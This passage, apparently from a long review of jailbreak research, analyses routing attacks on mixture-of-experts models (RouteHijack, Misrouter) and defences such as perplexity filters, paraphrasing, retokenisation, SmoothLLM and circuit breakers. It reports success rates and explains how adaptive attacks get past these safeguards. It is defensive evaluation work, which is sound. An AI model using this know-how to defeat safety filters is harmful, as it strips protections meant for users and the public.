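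RouteHijack's universal suffixes succeeded on an average of 69.3% of StrongREJECT requests across Xu and Belguith's seven models, compared with 21.9% for plain GCG. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RouteHijack succeeded on 70.6% of requests and GCG on none. RouteHijack's suffixes lowered accuracy on five ordinary language tests by an average of 1.3 percentage points, so they don't work by making the model incoherent.

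Xu and Belguith removed the terms one at a time to find out what each contributes. The last column of the table shows how much the full attack changed the probability of the refusal experts at the last prompt token.

| Model | Full attack | Without promoting harmful experts | Without penalising refusal words | Without suppressing refusal experts | Change in refusal experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
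| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.6% | 58.2% | 30.3% | 2.9% | −65.7% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.7% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 7.5% | −7.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.1% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 32.8% | −30.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 87.2% | 73.8% | 47.8% | 0% | −31.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 89.1% | 75.0% | 40.9% | 6.4% | −30.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 72.2% | 41.3% | 17.8% | 0% | +4.6% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 55.9% | 29.7% | 19.6% | 0% | −40.4% |
| Average | 69.3% | 50.2% | 29.1% | 7.1% | −28.8% |

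When the suppression term was removed and the result dropped to 7.1%, more than half of the answers on six of the seven models were disordered or irrelevant. The attack failed there because the text broke down, so the drop doesn't show that the models went back to refusing or that suppressing refusal experts is essential. Xu and Belguith think the search promoted a few harmful experts until they crowded out the ones needed for grammar. This is a little surprising, because the promotion term stops rewarding the search once those experts reach the limit.

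Without the penalty on refusal words, RouteHijack is a pure routing attack, and its average of 29.1% is only 7 points above plain GCG's. Most of RouteHijack's advantage over GCG therefore depends on the penalty, which involves no experts and could equally be used on a dense model. Xu and Belguith never tested the penalty without a routing term, either alone or added to plain GCG.

Earlier work doesn't make clear how the missing test would turn out. A loss that made refusal phrases improbable led Llama 2 to refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, which suggests that the penalty would do little by itself. But TAO-Attack's refusal penalty, combined with a target phrase, contributed a great deal on dense models. The terms may also interact, in which case it would be wrong to credit the refusal penalty with the whole 40-point difference. The ablations do show that the comparison with GCG, 69.3%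 against 21.9%, changes two things at once, so it can't measure the value of attacking the router.

Hunyuan-A13B makes the routing explanation harder to accept as it stands. The attack was supposed to lower the probability of the model's refusal experts at the last prompt token, but it rose by 4.64%. The probability of the harmful experts rose by only 2.58%. Yet the attack succeeded on 72.2% of requests, above the average. Across all seven models, the correlation between the reduction in refusal-expert probability and the success rate is about 0.25, too weak to mean much with so few models.

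Xu and Belguith call Hunyuan's case a delayed shift. In their account, the refusal penalty prevented an immediate refusal, the model began to comply, and the compliant opening then changed the routing of later tokens. Over the whole answer, the model used its refusal experts 6.9% less and its harmful experts 10.6% more. But they defined the two groups by which experts run during refusals and which run during harmful answers, so any attack that produces harmful answers should shift routing between them, even if it works entirely through the output. Separating cause from effect would require measuring the same shift under successful GCG suffixes, or holding the routing fixed while applying the suffix.

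Removing the promotion term on Hunyuan lowered success from 72.2% to 41.3%, so the routing terms did have some effect. An extra term can lead the search to a different, sometimes better, suffix without achieving what its designer intended.

Xu and Belguith also ran two attacks that control experts directly. The method from *SAFEx*, which disables refusal experts inside the model, averaged 33.3%, and another, which adjusts the router's scores, averaged 17.0%. If routing is what matters, an attacker who can change it at will should do at least as well as one who can only influence it through the prompt. Xu and Belguith attribute the low rates to the incoherent output that such drastic interventions produce. The methods also target different experts, and neither includes a penalty on refusal words.

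### Transfer to related models

Xu and Belguith tested the suffixes on five models related to the ones they had used in the search. The average attack success rate rose from 27.7% without a suffix to 61.2% with one. The coding version of Qwen1.5-MoE already answered most requests without a suffix, so its rate had little room to rise. The largest increase was from 18.5% to 83.3%, on a version of Qwen1.5-MoE trained on how-to articles. On the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons before it answers, the rate rose from 0.6% to 27.8%.

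The fine-tuned versions have the same architecture as the original model and mostly the same weights. Xu and Belguith argue that such models keep the same routing scheme after fine-tuning, which would let a routing attack carry over. However, the earlier results from Fei and colleagues showed that plain GCG also carries over with little loss, so this kind of transfer doesn't require an attack on the router. In the same tests on fine-tuned versions, Misrouter averaged 38% and GCG 29%.

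RouteHijack also raised the average success rate on three models that accept images from 2.5% to 38.7%. Xu and Belguith gave these models the request and suffix as a picture of text, so the models received vectors computed from the picture instead of the token embeddings used in the search. It would be surprising if those vectors steered the router as intended, and they report no routing measurements for these models. They also did not test a picture with a random string in place of the suffix, which would have shown whether any strange text has this effect.

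### What Misrouter adds to an ordinary search

Misrouter places its optimised tokens before the request. It first searches for tokens that produce the desired routing, then adds the usual loss for a target phrase while keeping the routing loss. The routing loss also favours experts that the model uses for ordinary questions, which is meant to keep the answers coherent.

Misrouter has a modest advantage over GCG when the attack runs on the same model as the search. Averaged over six models, Misrouter succeeded on 43% of AdvBench requests and 38% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 31% and 29% for GCG. The largest gain on AdvBench was on GPT-OSS-20B, where GCG succeeded on 0% of requests and Misrouter on 24%. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only model on which Marbut and colleagues found that routing statistics identify experts that matter for refusal, but agreement on a single model may be a coincidence.

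On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Misrouter reached 2% on AdvBench and 5% on StrongREJECT, where RouteHijack reported 70.6%. On Mixtral, the StrongREJECT rates were 16.7% and 75.1%. Both attacks target the router, so something else must explain much of the difference, possibly RouteHijack's penalty on refusal words. The studies also label experts differently and report different results for plain requests and plain GCG.

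Fei and colleagues tested the parts of their loss separately on Qwen1.5-MoE. Their results are the best available estimate of what a routing loss adds, because the team kept the method and the model the same.

| Loss used in the search | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Target phrase only | 76% | 63.3% |
| Routing only | 36% | 21.7% |
| Both from the start | 88% | 73.3% |
| Routing first, then target phrase only | 88% | 75.0% |
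| Routing first, then both | 96% | 80.0% |

Routing alone had a real effect, since the model gave no harmful answers to the same AdvBench requests without an attack. But it achieved less than half of what the target phrase did. Adding the routing loss in two phases raised success by 20 points on AdvBench and 17 on StrongREJECT. If the samples contained 50 and 60 requests, as the rates suggest, that is ten more successes on each benchmark. The differences among the three combined versions amount to a few requests and could be chance. (The paper's text describes using both losses from the start as performing poorly, which its own figure of 88% contradicts.)

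Plain GCG already works on Qwen1.5-MoE, so the ablation doesn't show that a routing loss can make the search succeed where GCG fails. The results on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that it often can't.

The routing loss does not predict success well. On the same model and benchmark, two methods that use hand-written prompts reached a routing loss of 3.47, lower than Misrouter's 3.78, without using information from the router. They succeeded on 40% and 64% of requests, compared with Misrouter's 96%. Fei and colleagues conclude that favourable routing is not enough without a loss on the output.

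### Misrouter on hosted services

Fei and colleagues then tried the optimised prompts on six commercial services, running each search on an open model from the service's developer. They also combined Misrouter with FFA, an existing method that rewrites requests with a fixed template and needs no search. The table gives success rates on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, in that order.

| Service | Plain request | Misrouter | FFA | Misrouter with FFA |
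|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.7% | 2% / 5.0% | 18% / 5.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.7% | 6% / 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0% / 0% | 6% / 1.7% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 3.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 6% / 6.7% | 10% / 8.3% | 92% / 93.3% | 96% / 93.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 2% / 1.7% | 8% / 5.0% | 20% / 28.3% | 26% / 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 2% / 0% | 2% / 3.3% | 96% / 83.3% | 96% / 85.0% |

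Misrouter alone succeeded on 0% to 10% of requests, while plain requests succeeded on up to 6.7%. The paper's headline result is a rise in average success from 20.8% to 39.7%. The higher figure is for Misrouter combined with FFA, and the lower one is an average over four other methods, including GCG, which almost never transferred. FFA alone averages 35% over the table and the combination 40%, so adding Misrouter gained about 5 points. Fei and colleagues did not combine FFA with a GCG prefix or a random one, so it is unclear whether the routing loss caused that gain.

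It is also unclear whether all six services use MoE models. Fei and colleagues list them as such, but they give no evidence for GPT-4o mini or Phi-4, and the expert counts in their list belong to the open models used for the search. If either service runs a dense model, a higher success rate there can't come from its routing. Those two services account for about half of the gain over FFA. On the other four, the combination averages 55%, compared with 52% for FFA.

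### Strengthening the experts

Fei and colleagues tested two defences against Misrouter, apparently on Qwen1.5-MoE, since the undefended success rates match that model's. The first gave further safety training to experts that harmful requests rarely reach. It reduced Misrouter's success from 96% to 30% on AdvBench and from 80% to 26.7% on StrongREJECT. The second raised the router's scores for the experts most associated with refusal, which reduced success to 44% and 41.7% respectively.

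The paper concludes that both defences fail and that neither substantially reduces the success rate. That is hard to reconcile with its figures, because the extra training prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks and the change to the router prevented about half. An attack that still works on 30% of requests is a serious problem, so neither defence would be sufficient alone. Fei and colleagues also argue that training many experts takes computation and makes them less specialised, and that always favouring the same experts makes the model less capable. Both objections are plausible, but the paper does not measure either effect.

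Misrouter's routing loss was slightly lower with the extra training defence than without it, 3.64 compared with 3.78 on AdvBench. The prompts apparently still steered the router as intended, but the experts they reached had become more likely to refuse. An attacker might recover some of the lost success by relabelling the experts after the defence is applied, but the paper doesn't state whether the attack in this test did so.

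Xu and Belguith propose two further defences without testing them. Developers could train models to spread refusal over more experts, or services could monitor the router's scores at the last prompt token for unusual drops in the refusal experts' probability. The second defence might miss attacks on some models, because in their own results the drop was only 7% on Phi-3.5-MoE and there was none on Hunyuan, though it exceeded 25% on the other five models.

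Ordinary safety training may create the weak experts that such attacks target. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes an "alignment shortcut", in which training teaches the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The training loss falls, but the other experts remain as likely to answer such requests as before. The paper proposes training the weak experts while the routing stays fixed, so that requests can't be routed around them, and then adjusting the router. This resembles the more successful of the two defences Fei and colleagues tried.

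In a later paper, *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) applied safety training only to the shared experts, which routing can't bypass. They found neurons linked to safety in both kinds of expert, though these were only 63% to 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones. The training used pairs of safe and unsafe answers and changed at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with, before and after the training, and its average score on five capability tests.

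| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The method reduces capability very little, which weakens the objection that safety training for experts must substantially reduce capability. It protects much less against jailbreak prompts than against plain requests, and all four models still complied with at least 24% of the jailbreak prompts. None of the attacks that Meng and colleagues list optimises a suffix against the router, so the method's effect on RouteHijack or Misrouter is unknown.

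In principle, the method should weaken the routing part of those attacks, because a suffix can't steer a token away from an expert that always runs. It doesn't stop an attacker from going back to a loss on the output. Shared experts are the easiest part of an MoE layer to attack with that loss, because their gradient doesn't depend on the top-k choice. The method also can't be used on models without shared experts, including GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

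## Defences that rely on breaking the gradient

Expert routing removes part of the gradient as a side effect of saving computation. A defender can also remove it on purpose by putting a step with no useful gradient between the user's text and the model. This step needs no retraining, so it works even with a model whose weights the defender can't change, and it prevents an attacker from running GCG directly on the whole system.

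However, inputs that make the model comply may still exist when one search fails to find them. An attacker may find them with a surrogate gradient, by testing more candidates, or by searching on an undefended copy of the model. Researchers attacking image classifiers documented this problem years before GCG appeared.

### The lesson from image classifiers

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attack without a usable slope. Some contained non-differentiable steps, some used randomness that made the slope from a single run misleading, and some ran such long chains of computation that the slope vanished or exploded. The researchers built attacks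 for each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set for attackers.

One of the six was thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a slightly different brightness usually gives the same row. The developers' own attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding in the backward pass and reduced it to 0%.

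The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked examples generated as it learns. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which meant the model never trained on the stronger examples it would later face.

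Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging over many random choices, which its developers had dismissed as "computationally impossible", and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defence, but accuracy under attack was only 47% for one and 15% for the other, and the attack on the second was allowed a smaller change to the image.

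They also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack with them. Others are that a single large step does better than many small ones, or that random sampling finds failures the gradient attack missed. It is also a sign if allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or if an attack with no limit on changes doesn't always succeed. Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its developers' own results. Images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

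The problem persisted after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a newer image defence whose loss surface is so jagged that ordinary gradient descent is unlikely to succeed. Much of the jaggedness disappeared when the researchers held the defence's random choices constant. Two existing tests for hidden gradients would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

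The warning signs are harder to interpret for language models, because GCG often does badly even on models with no added defence. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, attacked ten open models that had only a system prompt asking for safe behaviour. GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average, while the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses no gradient, succeeded on 89%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 10% and 97%. The random search also uses a hand-written template. Even so, an ordinary model can look safe under GCG and fail almost every time under another attack, so a low GCG success rate on a defended model is weak evidence for the defence.

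### Perplexity filters

Adversarial suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure this. The perplexity of a text is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above a threshold.

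Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. If 180 ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and 20 suffix tokens have 0.0001 each, the overall perplexity is only about 20. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately, so a window inside the suffix would have a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions in 2023 on five models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. At most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the plain filter also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed one rejected 9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter rejected 16%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many for a filter that discards prompts, and suggest using it to decide which prompts need further checks.

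A perplexity filter doesn't remove the gradient of the model behind it. The filter's output is a hard yes or no, but the attacker can add the perplexity itself to the loss. When Jain and colleagues did this, GCG had difficulty finding suffixes that had low perplexity and still made the attack work. When almost all the suffixes passed the plain filter, only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack succeeded about as often as requests with no suffix. Shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter more often and made the attack more successful, but most still failed that filter.

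Boreiko and colleagues argue that these results gave a false sense of security. Their own filter uses a bigram model, a table of how often one token follows another, built from about a trillion tokens of text. It checks windows of eight tokens and lets through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. It blocked almost all the standard suffixes from GCG and random search. They then changed both searches to consider only swaps that pass the filter. With this change, the filter lowered the average success rate from 28% to 24% for GCG and from 89% to 82% for random search. The largest reductions were on Llama 2 7B, from 36% to 24% for GCG and from 82% to 63% for random search.

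The two studies used very different filters, so better attacks can't explain all of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter rejected about ninety times as many ordinary prompts, and a filter that strict would probably have stopped more of the adapted attacks. But a service that wants to reject only one ordinary prompt in a thousand can't expect a bigram filter to do much against an attacker who knows about it. The filter can still catch suffixes copied from elsewhere, and it takes little compute to run. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that perplexity filtering is also less effective against attacks that produce more predictable text.

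### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence has another language model rewrite the prompt before the target model receives it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but need not preserve an odd string of tokens exactly. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the rewriting step because its output is newly generated text, often from a model whose weights are secret.

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes. The table shows the attack success rates.

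| Target model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. It helped little on Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without a suffix. The small improvement on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

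Ordinary users get worse answers. Quality scores on a standard set of instructions fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. One reason is that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information.

An attacker with access to the paraphraser can attack it too. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama 2 7B, acting as the paraphraser, output a ten-token suffix exactly. This is a single demonstration, and they expect the attack to be much harder if the paraphraser is secret. The paraphraser therefore needs protection too, a concern that *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* raises about helper models in general. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) still used paraphrasing as a baseline defence, with GPT-4 as the paraphraser.

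### Retokenisation

A milder defence leaves the text unchanged but varies how the tokenizer splits it. For example, "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. The splits are random, so the model receives different tokens from the ones the search optimised, and the attacker can't compute a gradient through the splitting step.

Jain and colleagues found that this weakened the suffixes but did not disable them. At the setting that worked best, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose slightly on Falcon, from 70% to 78%. With the defence, a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on 48% of instructions for Vicuna, down from 54%, and on 49% for Guanaco, down from 53%. Prompts also took up more tokens.

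Retokenisation can also weaken a model's safety training. On Vicuna, harmful requests with no adversarial suffix succeeded 11% of the time with the defence and 6% without it. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation and do so less reliably when the text is split differently. They suggest including randomly split text in safety training.

They also tried suffixes made of single characters separated by spaces, which a tokenizer can't split further. With the defence on, these did no better than the original suffixes on Vicuna or Guanaco. But they searched for these suffixes with the defence off, so the search could not select for strings that survive random splitting. A more demanding test would use an attack that averages over many random splits, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomised image defences.

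### Random character changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also disrupts the suffix at random, but repeats the process several times and takes a vote. The method is based on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. In the paper's test, unaltered suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2. Randomly altering 10% of a suffix's characters brought the success rate below 1% for some kinds of change, though the paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about which kinds.

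The defence makes N copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It doesn't require locating a suffix or detecting whether one is present. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority group. Neither the character changes nor the vote, which is a hard threshold, provides a usable gradient.

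If each altered copy produces a harmful answer with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j > N/2,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. With ten copies, the result is 0.015% for p = 0.1 and 17% for p = 0.4. For p = 0.8 it is 97%, so the vote actually helps an attacker whose string survives most changes. The defence depends entirely on the strings being fragile.

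In Robey and colleagues' experiments, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters in each. With two copies, the rate was 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary English. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

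Running ten altered copies of each message takes ten times the computation, and the altered characters make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off for character-level changes unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead.

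Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids most of the loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is "no jailbreak". As printed, that rule looks unsafe, because if a suffix works on the original prompt but fails on the altered copies, the system returns the harmful answer to the original. Robey and colleagues report that the variant was about as robust as the standard version, so the description may contain a mistake.

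SmoothLLM also came with a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and found that success declines gradually and doesn't reach zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.165 e^(−0.112k) + 0.043,

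which gives 9.7% after ten changes and never falls below 4.3%. Their revised guarantee allows an attack to survive k or more changes with a small probability ε.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra choose ε using success rates averaged over many suffixes, which can hide differences between suffixes. A rate of 10% could mean that every suffix survives one change in ten, so a vote over ten copies would stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in ten survives every change, and the vote would stop none of those. An attacker who can try many suffixes will look for the ones that survive most often. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

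Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. They replaced its character changes with a differentiable surrogate that blurs the tokens, optimised suffixes against the surrogate, and tried them on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. That is some evidence for SmoothLLM, but it could equally mean that blurring tokens is a poor substitute for changing characters. Whether Rando and colleagues' attack on Chameleon worked also depended on the choice of surrogate.

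Later work has not settled the question. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a successor but uses only PAIR to test it adaptively, on the grounds that only black-box attacks can adapt to it. This excludes attacks that use surrogate gradients and white-box searches that use exact tests. Attack papers can also make the defence look weaker than it is. The version of SmoothLLM in *NonTextual Target Attack* changes only 1% of the characters, which is one or two in a typical prompt, and passes a single altered copy to the model without a vote. A successful attack on that version would reveal little about the original.

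### Hiding the gradient or breaking the string

Testing a defence on suffixes found on the undefended model shows which of two kinds of protection it provides. If the suffixes still work, the defence can only have made new ones harder to find. If they fail, the defence has broken or blocked the strings themselves, and it will do so whether they were found with GCG or random search, or copied from a website.

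| Step | Hides the gradient | Effect on a finished suffix | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k expert routing | Partly | None | Any suffix that works on the model |
| Perplexity filter | Only that of its own verdict | Blocks it without changing it | Strings made of more common token pairs, and fluent text |
| Paraphrasing | Yes | Usually removes it | Harmful requests that work in plain words, and prompts that control the paraphraser |
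| Retokenisation | Yes | Sometimes breaks it | About half of ordinary suffixes on two of three models |
| SmoothLLM | Yes | Nearly always breaks it | Sturdier strings and some fluent attacks |

Breaking the string is more valuable protection than breaking the gradient, but the attacker's search still matters. GCG suffixes are fragile partly because the usual loss doesn't reward robustness. An attacker who knows the defence can test candidate suffixes through it and keep those that survive, though the lack of a gradient makes them harder to find.

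For SmoothLLM with ten copies, exact tests in a standard GCG run would take about 2.6 million model evaluations instead of 256,000. Researchers disagree about whether requiring this much more computation counts as security. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Jain and colleagues reply that attacks on text already take so much computation that a large further increase would matter to a realistic attacker. If a filter makes every test take a lot of computation, it can look robust merely because nobody has used enough to attack it properly. Boreiko and colleagues chose a bigram filter over one based on a language model partly to avoid this problem.

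Both sides have a point, but the argument that a harder search deters attackers is weak if they can reuse the result. A tenfold increase in search effort could deter someone who needs a new suffix for every request, but it would deter far fewer attackers if one universal suffix works for thousands of requests or if someone publishes it.

### What adaptive testing found in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest test of published defences for language models. It examined twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, including protective prompts, special training, separate detectors and secret checks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and didn't limit their computation tightly. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks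 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the main discussion, the lowest success rate given for the strongest attack on any defence is 71%.

Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of the twelve defences, a protective prompt called RPO that its developers had optimised with gradients. GCG succeeded on 96% of requests and a reinforcement learning attack on 98%. The paper doesn't explain for each defence why GCG was or wasn't used, but it describes current gradient attacks on text as unreliable and recommends methods that work directly on text. For each defence, the team picked the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. Most of the results therefore come from reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively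 succeeded in all of them.

These attackers did not need the model's gradient, so a defence that only hides it would not have slowed them. The twelve defences did not include a perplexity filter, a paraphraser, retokenisation or SmoothLLM, so the study does not show how those four would have performed. It does give a strong reason to distrust results from non-adaptive tests of them.

### Changing the model instead

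Adversarial training leaves the gradient intact and is meant to remove the failures an attacker would find. This is feasible for image classifiers, where attacks take little compute, but a single GCG suffix can take hours to find, even on several GPUs, and training would need a great many suffixes.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried an approximation of adversarial training that takes less compute. They mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data of small models and taught the models to refuse them. For Alpaca, this lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but GCG suffixes still succeeded 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated the same token in response to almost everything. Since none of the training prompts contained optimised suffixes, these failures don't show that real adversarial training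 would fail.

Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations during a harmful answer, come closer to a working defence against suffixes. They leave every step of the model as differentiable as before, which shows that a gradient attack can fail even when no gradient is missing. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, GCG almost always failed against them with the usual target phrase, but did better with the REINFORCE loss. Nasr and colleagues report 100% attack success on HarmBench using reinforcement learning. GCG evidently failed more because its loss and search were poorly chosen than because there were no harmful outputs to find.

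Nasr and colleagues think defences of this kind fail because they train on a fixed or weak set of attacks, and a model that learns to resist those may not resist others. They note that in image classification, only training that optimises new attacks throughout has given meaningful robustness, and only against the type of attack used. Faster searches such as Soft-GCG could make such training practical for language models, though a defence trained on their suffixes might still be vulnerable to attacks written in persuasive English.

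### What a sound evaluation includes

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to argue that none does. Testing can't prove that claim, but it can make it much harder to dismiss. The claim must specify what the attacker knows, which parts of the defence are secret and how many attempts the attacker gets. Athalye and colleagues would allow secrets such as the model's weights or the random choices made during a run, but they find a threat model unconvincing unless the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

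Evaluators should design the attack after the defence is final and adapt it to that defence. If the defence has a non-differentiable step, they should try a surrogate gradient, average over any randomness, and score every final suffix on the real system. They should also run the same search with random candidates in place of the gradient shortlist. If random candidates do as well, the gradient attack is not a meaningful test of the defence. The evaluation should also include attacks that use no gradient, suffixes transferred from other models, and prompts written by people. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an example as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Averaging each attack separately can hide that different attacks succeed on different examples.

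A slow attack can look like a failed one under a fixed compute limit, so evaluations should plot success against computation and continue the search until the curve levels off. They should also test plain harmful requests with the defence switched on, since retokenisation made some of these more successful. To show the effect on ordinary users, they should report how many harmless prompts the defence rejects, how much worse the answers become, and how much longer they take.

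Finally, changing the judge can affect the measured attack success rate more than a defence does. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) first used a rule-based judge and found attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. With a judge that assessed the content of the answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Judging errors are especially likely when a defence garbles the prompt. When SmoothLLM changed too many characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak.
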